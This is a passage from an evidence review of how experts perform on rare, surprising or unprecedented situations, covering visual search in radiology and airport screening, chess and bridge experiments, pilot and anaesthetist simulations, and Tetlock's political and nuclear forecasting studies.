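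Nearly all radiologists could therefore recognise the tumour, and what they noticed depended mostly on the question they had in mind. The commander who evacuated the burning house was already paying attention to how the fire behaved. Experts are probably good at noticing oddities in what they are watching and much less reliable elsewhere.

### Remedies

Many obvious remedies for the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer, filming them as they search, and showing them the parts of the picture they have not yet looked at. Having two people search the same pictures worked in one study but not in another. Asking people to pick the item that looks most like the target eliminated the effect, but they had to pick something in every bag. When researchers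 then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, have worked better. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a 2007 paper. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the bursts were the only remedy that helped people find more rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting fake targets helped people find more of the real ones, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to 20%.

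Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had a better result with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Scattering known targets through the task worked about as well as a burst, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. Airports in many countries already do something similar for training and monitoring, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the officer afterwards.

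The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones. In another experiment, 81 students searched for both T and O, and one of the letters made up 80% of the inserted targets. Students found 79% of the real targets of that letter, up from 71% without insertions. For the other letter, the rise from 67% to 70% could have been chance. Eye tracking suggested that the students had learned to look first at shapes like the frequent target. Insertions could therefore help a radiologist find a rare sign that a textbook describes, but they can't include threats that nobody has thought of.

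Software can also read the images, and its threshold need not become stricter after many normal ones in a row. In the Singapore study, AI assistance increased the share of cancers found by 4.7 percentage points for junior residents and 8.7 for senior residents. The consultants' gain of 2 points could be due to chance. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) tested three AI programs on chest X-rays from health screening, where disease is rare. All three detected more suspected lung cancers than the human first readers, but they also produced 65 to 147 false alarms per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the human readers. The software's higher detection rate may therefore come from a looser threshold, better discrimination or both.

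## Do experienced people keep their advantage when the situation is new?

A radiologist looking for a rare cancer knows what it looks like. In other situations, familiar patterns may no longer hold because the parts are arranged in an unfamiliar way, the rules have changed, or a known emergency occurs unexpectedly. Researchers can stage all of these situations. We start with games, which give the clearest tests because an experimenter can change one thing at a time and players' results show how good they are.

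### Memory for boards that make no sense

Chase and Simon found that chess masters lost their memory advantage when the pieces were placed at random, but later studies found that a small advantage remains. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) collects experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tried to recall shuffled material from a field, such as chess positions, musical notes or lines of computer code. The experts remembered more in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. In a group of half experts and half novices, a correlation of 0.29 would mean that a randomly chosen expert remembered more than a randomly chosen novice about two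 times in three.

The usual explanation is that chess experts store many *chunks*, small groups of pieces that often occur together. When pieces are placed at random, a few form familiar groups by chance, and masters notice more of these because they know more groups. Theories in which masters remember a board as a whole, or by its strategy, can't explain the masters' advantage here, because a random board has no familiar overall pattern or strategy.

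The advantage seems to depend on how much order remains after shuffling. It was largest for musicians, with a correlation of 0.69. Sala and Gobet point out that one set of music experiments used only five notes, each in one of nine positions, which leaves far less room for disorder than 20 to 25 chess pieces on 64 squares. This explanation came after the result and rests on five small samples, but it fits the theory.

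Changing the rules of a game tests judgement more closely than asking players to remember a board. Remembering a position is a different skill from judging it, and players never need a good move in a position that could not arise in a game.

### Bridge with new rules

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected the game's appearance and others its deeper structure. The changes included a new bidding procedure, according to Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* (1998). Novices suffered more from the changes in appearance, while experts suffered more from the deeper ones.

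Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the experts in this experiment still played the modified game better than the novices did, although people often cite the experiment as evidence that expertise makes people rigid. The experts lost more skill than the novices because they had more to begin with.

When a change in the rules makes some knowledge useless, experts should lose more than novices because they had more of that knowledge. A larger loss is therefore not evidence of rigidity by itself. Suppose experts score 90 and novices 50 under the old rules, and 65 and 45 under the new ones. The experts have lost 25 points and the novices 5, but the experts still score higher. If the new rules made all earlier knowledge useless, both groups might score 40. The experts would then have lost 50 points and the novices 10, even if the experts had adapted perfectly.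 Evidence of rigidity would have to include something more, such as experts doing worse than people who never had the knowledge.

### When experts end up worse

In a few cases, experienced people have done worse than novices when the situation was new. Wiley reports a study by Marchant and colleagues (1991) in which accountants and novices read about a tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly. Unlike the novices, they were in the habit of allowing those deductions.

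Two other examples are weaker. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, and waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people with less experience of serving drinks. Wiley gave people a word-association puzzle and found that those who knew more about baseball did worse when their knowledge suggested a wrong answer. Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were not experts in the task they failed. Bartenders are experts at carrying drinks without spilling them, which doesn't require a theory of how liquid sits in a tilted glass.

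That objection is fair if the question is whether experts are inflexible in their own field. It matters less for unprecedented events, because the people who face them are often experts in a related task, as the fire chiefs at the World Trade Center were.

| Task | What changed | Did the experienced lose more? | Who did better afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling chess positions and similar material | Order removed | Usually | Experts, by a modest margin |
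| Bridge | Deep rules | Yes | Experts |
| Tax deductions | One law | Not known | Novices |
| Water in a tilted container | Different task | Not known | People with less experience |

### A familiar answer that hides a better one

People can also fail to adapt when their old method still works but a better one is available. In 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method. Over 80% then kept using it on two puzzles that had a much shorter solution. 64% failed a further puzzle that could be solved only the short way, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from the German word for a mental set.

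Bilalić and colleagues showed chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move pattern that young players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

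Every player who had missed the short win found it in this second version, so they knew enough to see it. In a second experiment, players were given four tactical problems and asked to find the best move within five minutes. Weaker players saw only the versions without the familiar answer, and their results showed how hard the better answer was to find on its own.

| Players | Strength above the average player, in standard deviations | Found the three-move mate | Found the best move in the four problems |
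|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar answer available* | | | |
| Grandmasters | more than 5 | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 35% |
| *Familiar answer removed* | | | |
| Class A | 2 | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | 1 | 13% | 66% |
| Class C | 0 | 0% | 47% |

Seeing the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations below them, normally a gap too large to overcome. The effect was also much stronger than other experts expected. Twelve of them, after looking at both solutions to the mate puzzle, guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

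The masters and class B players in the table solved different problems, so their results don't show that masters did as badly as class B players would have on the same problem. A class B player who saw the smothered mate would presumably have been distracted too. Bilalić and colleagues did find that weaker players were distracted by a familiar answer in an easier problem, which every expert solved but fewer than half of the class C players did. The experts' performance fell a great deal, but there is no sign that they did worse than weaker players facing the same position.

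Effort does not explain why the strongest players did best. In the mate puzzle, everyone noticed the smothered mate first, then looked for something better. Those who failed to find it searched for 8 or 9 seconds, about as long as those who succeeded. A later paper, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), reports that expert players kept looking back at information that fitted their first idea, even when they believed they were searching for alternatives. A player may therefore sincerely report having looked for alternatives and found none.

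The strongest players may have known the better answer well enough for it to come to mind. In three of the four tactical problems, some of them saw it before the familiar one. Bilalić and colleagues tried to remove this difference in knowledge in a third experiment with 12 specialists in a particular opening. The first position called for a standard plan. The second contained a well-known detail that made the plan bad. The third kept that detail but had other changes that made the plan good again. All 12 players solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, but none of the other seven players did.

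Of these tests, the third position is the closest to a new event, because a sign that had always warned players against a plan no longer applied. The weaker specialists mentioned the right plan but dismissed it. The grandmasters also disliked it at first, but they disliked the alternatives too and examined it again. The experiment was small, with 12 people, and even specialists may differ in what they know about an opening.

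These puzzles are also limited in what they can show about danger, because a smothered mate wins the game and a player who misses the shorter win loses nothing. When other researchers tracked players' eyes in positions where the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. A familiar idea seems hardest to abandon when it is good enough.

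### Cognitive entrenchment

Management researchers call the rigidity that may come with expertise *cognitive entrenchment*. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, defines it as a high level of stability in a person's schemas, the organised knowledge they use to interpret what happens in a field. An entrenched accountant, for example, would still see a payment as deductible after the law had changed. Dane argues that experts can avoid entrenchment because it also depends on their working environment and where they direct their attention.

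The chess results count against the simplest version of the idea, that people become more rigid as they gain expertise. Among players who were all experts, the stronger the player, the more easily they found the better answer. The results for accountants fit the idea well, and those for bridge players fit it partly.

Dane's fuller version could fit all three. Tournament players meet a new position in every game and opponents punish routine moves, whereas a standard deduction may stay the same for decades. That would explain why chess players stay flexible and accountants don't. However, nobody in these studies measured how stable the participants' schemas were. If researchers infer entrenchment only from a failure to adapt, entrenchment can't also explain that failure. To test the theory, they would have to compare how equally skilled people from stable and changing parts of the same field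 handle the same new problem.

### Pilots who knew the drill

Emergencies add surprise and time pressure. Airline pilots regularly rehearse the main ones, but they usually know roughly what is coming. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well pilots respond when they don't. Aviation Week's *NASA Tackles Memorized Pilot Training* reports that they put 18 seasoned Boeing 747 captains and first officers through emergencies in a simulator. According to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), the pilots handled emergencies without fault when they came in the form that pilots practise, but often struggled or made critical errors when the circumstances were different.

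The pilots remembered the right response but failed to recognise when to use it. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated this step more carefully in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They had 20 airline pilots, with about 7,000 flying hours on average, practise recovering from a *stall*, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose first, although the aircraft may already be falling.

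After the practice, each pilot faced the same stall in two runs, flown in random order. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator subtly raised the nose. In one run, the pilots knew that the plane would stall when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed that the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement. Just before the stall, the researchers asked them to look away from the instruments and rate how sick they felt.

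| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before correcting anything else | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

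On average the pilots carried out 2.3 of the four steps when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they didn't. No pilot did better when surprised. They had practised the procedure shortly before, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference. Landman and colleagues suggest that a surprised pilot first has to replace one understanding of the situation with another, which takes effort and time. One pilot said he had been thinking of the task differently and had to switch.

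When surprised, all 20 pilots still recovered from the stall without approaching any safety limit, and they lost only about 185 feet (12%) more altitude than when they expected it. They also took about two seconds longer to react, partly because they had been looking away. Even when they expected the stall, the pilots did not perform the steps of the procedure fully automatically, and better training might have made them more resistant to surprise.

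Both experiments show that surprise can disrupt a rehearsed skill even in experienced pilots, but neither included novices, so they can't show whether experience helps. Someone with 100 flying hours might have done far worse in a surprise stall, or might have missed fewer extra steps because they would have completed fewer even when expecting the stall.

### Anaesthetists in staged crises

Studies of anaesthetists do compare people with more and less experience. An anaesthetist keeps the patient breathing and stable during an operation, and most operations are uneventful. In the late 1980s, David Gaba and Abe DeAnda built a simulated operating theatre to study what happens when something goes wrong. In *The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents* (1989), they gave 19 trainees five problems, including a disconnected breathing circuit, a dangerously irregular heartbeat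 and a cardiac arrest. They timed how long each trainee took to notice each problem and start correcting it.

In *Role of experience in the response to simulated critical incidents*, DeAnda and Gaba (1991) then gave the same problems to eight experienced anaesthetists. This group tended to react faster than the trainees, but its lead over second-year trainees was not statistically significant. DeAnda and Gaba concluded that most trainees seemed to have learned to respond adequately by the end of their second year. Reactions varied widely within each group, and the experienced anaesthetists still made unplanned errors.

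The similarity to second-year trainees is weak evidence because the study was small. With eight people in one group and nine in the other, it had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the veterans were about one and a half standard deviations better, so it could easily have missed a useful advantage. The errors are better evidence, since a handful of people is enough to show that experience doesn't prevent them. In another small study, *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), ten trainees, ten teaching-hospital specialists and ten private practitioners treated emergencies on a computer screen. Some specialists with years of practice made serious errors in that study too.

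In a later and much larger study, run from 2012 to 2014, researchers at eight American simulation centres filmed 263 fully qualified anaesthetists managing 20-minute crises with a mannequin and actors. The anaesthetists had nine years of practice on average. A panel had agreed in advance on 16 to 20 essential steps for each crisis, and trained anaesthetists rated the videos.

In a typical crisis the participants completed 81% of the steps. The raters judged that the anaesthetist in charge performed at the level expected of a qualified specialist in 70% of the crises. This share ranged from 57% for poisoning by a local anaesthetic to 85% for hidden bleeding. Overall ratings for technical skill ranged from 1 to 9, the full scale.

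Age was the only personal characteristic that predicted performance. The odds of a satisfactory rating were 2.7 times as high for anaesthetists under 40 as for those over 50 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.4). For example, if 60% of the older group had been rated satisfactory, about 80% of the younger group would have been. Previous experience of simulators made no measurable difference.

The result suggests that extra decades of ordinary practice don't improve the handling of rare crises and may coincide with a decline. It doesn't show that beginners outperform experts, because the younger anaesthetists were not novices. They had also trained more recently, when crisis training was more common, and older specialists may have been less comfortable with a mannequin. Only 35 participants were 50 or older. As in the studies of older doctors, nobody can separate the effects of ageing from those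 of outdated training or lack of practice.

When a local anaesthetic has poisoned the heart, doctors have to change the standard resuscitation by giving less adrenaline and avoiding several common drugs. In that crisis, 94% of the teams gave the specific antidote but only 7% made these changes, a result that resembles the chess experiments. Perhaps people followed the practised routine automatically while they attended to the unusual part. It is also possible that some of them didn't know the rule, or that the raters had trouble seeing whether someone had deliberately left out a drug.

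Skill can't explain all the variation between people. Most participants led only one crisis, so their scores also depended on whether they were having a good day, whether the crisis suited their usual work, and who rated them. Two raters scoring the same video disagreed in 28% of cases about whether the performance was satisfactory. The wide range of scores therefore doesn't prove that some anaesthetists are reliably excellent in a crisis and others reliably poor.

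The arrival of a colleague helped more consistently than any personal characteristic. A second anaesthetist, who knew nothing about the case, joined partway through each crisis. About a third of the unsatisfactory performances became satisfactory once the two worked together, and only one satisfactory performance became unsatisfactory. Some of this improvement may come from more time and another pair of hands. But the second anaesthetist also hasn't spent ten minutes on the first diagnosis, which could matter if a first idea makes the alternatives harder to see.

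### What a simulator leaves out

A mannequin can't show everything a patient does. In the 2012 to 2014 study, an actor had to mention that the patient felt warm, which an anaesthetist would normally notice by touch. Experienced people may rely more than beginners do on such cues and on knowing their own theatre and team. If so, a simulation would make them look worse than they are.

Other differences between simulations and real work make people in general look better. Anaesthetists on a simulation course know that something is about to go wrong, whereas at work a crisis may follow hundreds of uneventful operations. A course therefore removes the problem, described in the previous section, that people search less hard for a target they rarely meet. Simulators also carry no risk of death, and the pilots in the stall experiment felt no measurably greater anxiety when surprised, so the results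 leave out any effect of fear.

Simulated crises also start too late to test prevention. A veteran may be better at noticing that a patient is likely to bleed, or at refusing to operate without enough blood in stock, but a study that starts with the bleeding doesn't measure either skill.

Designers have to know what an event looks like before they can simulate it. The anaesthetists' simulated crises had published guidelines, and the scores measured how closely people followed them. Simulators can therefore test how people handle rare or surprising events, but not unprecedented ones, for which nobody has written down the right answer.

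### The Hudson landing and Air France 447

People often cite two flights from 2009 in place of this missing evidence. On 15 January, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese soon after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines below 3,000 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. On 1 June, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew didn't recover it. All 228 people on board died.

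Sullenberger's nearly 20,000 flying hours seem to have helped him land on the Hudson, but much of the situation was familiar. The aircraft still responded to the controls, and he had flown gliders and air force jets. Landman and colleagues excluded pilots with either background from their experiment, to keep the participants similar, so their results may not apply to people like him. Luck also helped, because the accident happened in daylight and ferries were close enough to pick up the passengers quickly.

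The Air France accident can be interpreted in more than one way. The co-pilot at the controls had fewer than 3,000 flying hours, which suggests that inexperience was to blame. But the captain, who had nearly 11,000, did not save the aircraft either. He returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, so he had missed the start of the problem, and by then the aircraft had stalled and the instruments were confusing. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and flown on safely, but few people have heard of them.

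Both flights became famous because of how they ended, and nobody can rerun them with different pilots to test whether experience explains the good ending or surprise explains the bad one. The stall experiment is better evidence that surprise matters, because each pilot faced the same event once as a surprise and once expecting it. The same kind of mistake can be fatal in flight, as it was on Air France 447.

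### How much of the old knowledge still has to hold

The experiments suggest that two things decide whether experts stay ahead. One is how much of their extra knowledge still applies, and the other is how much harm the outdated part does. A rough model makes this clearer. Let *K* be the advantage that experts have in familiar cases, *s* the share of their extra knowledge that still holds, and *h* the harm done by a piece of outdated knowledge compared with the benefit of a valid one. Then

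experts' advantage = *K* × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *h*]

and they stay ahead as long as *s* is greater than *h*/(1 + *h*).

| Harm of outdated knowledge (*h*) | Share of knowledge that must still hold |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the benefit of valid knowledge | 9% |
| Equal to it | 50% |
| Three times as large | 75% |

No experiment has measured these quantities, but the model fits the pattern of results. When chess pieces are placed at random, very little of a master's knowledge applies, but looking for familiar groups of pieces that aren't there does almost no harm, so a small advantage remains. Most of bridge stayed the same under the new rules, and the experts stayed ahead. In the tax study, the accountants' old rule gave the wrong answer to the question they had to settle, and the novices did better.

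The harm also depends on whether people can see that the old answer has failed. Chess experts dropped the familiar move when it was a blunder, but kept the smothered mate because it still won. Klein's commander left the burning house because the water wasn't working as it should. On a tax form, a disallowed deduction looks the same as an allowed one. Experience should therefore help most in new situations where mistakes quickly become visible, and is most likely to mislead where the familiar response looks right until it is too late to change it.

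The way experts encounter a new case can also affect which old case it reminds them of. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which expert bush firefighters gave opposite forecasts of a fire's path when the researchers set the problem in different contexts. One senior expert solved a contradictory version that confused all the others. Nobody can know beforehand how much existing knowledge will apply to an unprecedented event. Experts who have all learned the same patterns may be confident for the same reason, in which case their agreement adds little to any one expert's judgement.

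## Do specialists forecast world events better than informed outsiders?

Researchers cannot rerun a revolution to see who copes with it better, but they can ask specialists and outsiders for probabilities of the same future events and compare the forecasts with what happens. Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book did not find that experts forecast no better than chance, although people often cite it as proof of this.

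### Who forecast what

Tetlock tracked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, according to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*. He typically asked each expert about four countries, two inside their area of expertise and two outside it. For each country, he asked about 17 possible changes on average, such as whether the governing party would lose seats, hold steady or gain, and whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Most questions had three possible answers, and the expert gave a probability for each. WNYC counts more than 82,000 forecasts and the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* counts 28,000, probably because WNYC treats each of the three probabilities as a separate forecast.

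The same people therefore served as specialists on some countries and as informed outsiders on others, so differences in intelligence or education between the two groups can't explain the results. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the scores, which the table converts into plainer units. Short range means one or two years, and long range usually means three to five.

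| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short range | 15 points | 16% |
| Outsiders, short range | 15 points | 14% |
| Specialists, long range | 16 points | 13% |
| Outsiders, long range | 14 points | 13% |

Specialists were slightly better than outsiders at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't at short range, but slightly worse calibrated at long range. Neither difference would matter much to anyone using the forecasts. Specialists also overestimated the chance of rare events more than outsiders did, according to a summary of the book by the investment research site CXO Advisory. Perhaps specialists can think of more ways for a rare event to happen.

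Tetlock also compared styles of thinking, using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Hedgehogs forecast less accurately than foxes, and did especially badly on long-term questions in their own field. A person with one favourite theory may use extra knowledge to defend it.

### What the book did not show

The Maclean's article *Superforecasting offers a vigorous argument for common sense* repeats the popular claim that the experts were no more accurate on average than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. The chimpanzee stands for someone who gives every answer the same chance, which would have predicted none of the variation in outcomes, while the experts predicted 13% to 16% of it. Tetlock has rejected the chimpanzee version in print. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*,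 he called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book as a reason for ignoring experts on Brexit.

The popular version exaggerates a real weakness. According to the University of Pennsylvania's page, forecasters were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple rules that extrapolate from the past. A policymaker who wanted to know whether a leader would stay in office or growth would speed up could often have done as well by using the base rate as by asking a forecaster.

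How badly the experts appear to have done against chance also depends on the questions. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's questions were hard and offered only sensible answers. The experts could earn no credit for knowing, for example, that an economy would not grow by a million per cent. Easier questions would have made them look much better than chance without making them more useful.

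Berkeley undergraduates, given only a short briefing, did far worse than the experts. Kahneman and Klein's summary, that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, is therefore only partly right. The people who matched the specialists were highly educated professionals who followed world affairs. General knowledge of politics appears to help a lot, and specialising in one region appears to add little. The students also differed from the experts in age and education, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

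Accuracy fell toward chance after five years, as Tetlock and many others have said, but only from 16% of the variation to 13% for specialists, and from 14% to 13% for outsiders. The book has almost no evidence on forecasts for ten years or more, because few of them could be checked yet.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Some of Tetlock's questions ran until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts on two sets of them, on the spread of nuclear weapons and on changes to borders, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a chance of doing well.

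Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, and 34 did in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border would move.

The researchers classed people as specialists based on how they described their own work. On nuclear weapons, four of the 13 said they had spent a good part of their careers on the subject, and 11 of the 34 said they had done so and had also written about it. Nine of the 34 had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. On each topic, everyone else counted as an outsider, although the outsiders were also highly educated and some were specialists on the other topic.

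The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, for the two groups and for two simple benchmarks.

| Topic and period | Share that happened | Specialists | Outsiders | Always "no change" | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
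| *Nuclear, all periods* | 8% | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| *Borders, all periods* | 15% | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Specialists forecast better than outsiders on nuclear weapons, by a moderate 0.40 standard deviations. On borders, outsiders did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Over 10 and 25 years, both groups beat both benchmarks on both topics. Beating the base-rate benchmark is impressive because it used the true frequencies, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

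The nuclear specialists did better almost entirely because they were better at distinguishing declarations that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their resolution, which measures this ability, was 0.046, twice the outsiders' 0.023, and both groups were well calibrated. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the outsiders gave 52% and 13%.

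Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists and outsiders both slightly overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but outsiders did so more. When specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons spreading above 50%, they didn't spread 23% of the time, compared with 45% for outsiders. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate more, because exaggerating the dangers they study makes their work look important.

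The nuclear specialists' ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't also hardly declined with time. Their AUC, a measure of this ability on which 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for five years and 0.97 for 25, while the outsiders' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border questions, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 as the period lengthened, so outcomes were harder to distinguish on the five-year border questions than on the 25-year nuclear ones.

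### Three new nuclear powers

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that these results are fragile. The study was a side project, and forecasters had only about a minute for each country. The more serious problem is that only three countries declared themselves nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. These three countries count as five events because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years they collected forecasts. Pakistan's tests also followed India's, so those two cases were not independent.

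The researchers' statistical test compared the two groups on 126 combinations of country, year of asking and length of forecast. Many of the 126 results rise and fall together, since someone who expected Pakistan to test a weapon within ten years would also expect it within 25. The evidence for the specialists' lead is therefore weaker than the test suggests.

Forecasters also had to choose from 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and the researchers told them to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Forecasters could not give different answers for a country with a 4% chance of building a bomb and one with no chance. Experience with rare events might improve this kind of distinction. Rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it can matter greatly for the harsher logarithmic score. After the researchers replaced every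 zero with 1%, the specialists still had the better logarithmic score on nuclear weapons (0.12 against 0.18, where lower is better), and the groups were about equal on borders.

The specialists also did better when the researchers scored only the harder nuclear questions. They did this because anyone who read a serious newspaper in 1997 could dismiss Sweden or Brazil, and a specialist might gain just by being a little more certain about them. The specialists kept their advantage when the set contained only the three countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers, and when it also included Iran, or Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

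### What if history had gone differently?

A forecaster can be right by luck, so the researchers also rescored the forecasts as if events had turned out otherwise. They and their colleagues informally judged which alternatives had been reasonably likely since 1997, and the only one involving nuclear weapons was a nuclear-armed Iran. Counting Iran as a nuclear power increased the specialists' lead from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had given Iran a higher chance of getting the weapons than the outsiders had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired them, the lead would have shrunk to 0.36. For forecasts about borders, neither group had a clear lead when the researchers rescored them as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent.

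A nuclear war would have made a much bigger difference to the scores. In 1997 the researchers asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% for the next ten years and outsiders at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the outsiders would have scored better, averaging 0.73 on the questions about the first 10 and 25 years against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better).

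Specialists put the chance of ten years without a war at 95% and outsiders put it at 87%, so the fact that no war occurred is only weak evidence about which group judged the danger better. Their estimates for 100 years were almost the same, 40% and 42%, and nobody can finish scoring those until 2097.

### Why one topic rewarded expertise and the other did not

Three political scientists published commentaries on the study, and Tetlock and colleagues respond to them in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Daniel Treisman argued that expertise helps most when events are moderately regular. If causes work very regularly, outsiders can see the pattern too, and if every case is different, nobody can. The spread of nuclear weapons may be moderately regular, because a country needs uranium or plutonium, engineers, money and a reason to want the bomb, and few countries have all of these. Borders,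 by contrast, can change through a referendum, a civil war, an invasion or the collapse of a state.

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Paul Poast gives a similar but more technical explanation. Outsiders who follow the news on a nuclear programme will probably misread its progress and underestimate how hard it is to build a weapon. Following a border dispute takes less technical knowledge.

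Etel Solingen suggested that the outsiders had reasoned from a general theory of world politics, in which threatened countries that can build nuclear weapons eventually do so. That would lead them to overestimate the risk from countries such as Japan and South Korea. The average 25-year forecasts provide a partial test of this explanation.

| Country | Declared itself a nuclear power by the deadline | Specialists' average | Outsiders' average |
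|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| South Korea | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |
| 12 others | No | 4% | 8% |

The outsiders did give higher figures to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, but they also gave twice the specialists' figure to the 12 others, which were not obvious candidates under the theory. They may just have been less sure which countries to rule out. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that about half of the specialists' lead at 25 years came from the three countries that got the bomb, and the other half from giving lower figures to most of the rest.

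Tetlock and colleagues think specialists may have needed to ask only a few questions to forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. These are whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions or force could stop it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. If a short list of questions captures what specialists know, outsiders might be able to learn much of it quickly, but nobody has tested this for nuclear weapons.

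The nuclear specialists' success does not fit neatly with the idea that skill requires prolonged practice with quick feedback, since none of them had checked hundreds of 25-year forecasts against outcomes. But under that theory, people can also learn valid cues from other people's cases, and the specialists could study the physics of making a bomb and how earlier countries had built one or given up trying.

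The border result may also partly reflect how the researchers defined a specialist. The nine border specialists had written about secession or border disputes somewhere, but the questions covered places as far apart as Canada, Sudan and the Chinese frontier. A specialist on Quebec may know no more about Eritrea than a well-read outsider does. The study shows that having written about border conflict did not help people predict border changes around the world, but specialists on Ethiopia and Eritrea may still have been better at predicting changes to that border.

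All these explanations came after the results, and the study covered only two topics. Calling nuclear weapons a regular subject merely because specialists did well on it would be circular. To avoid this, someone would have to use Treisman's idea to predict, before seeing the results, on which new topics expertise helps.

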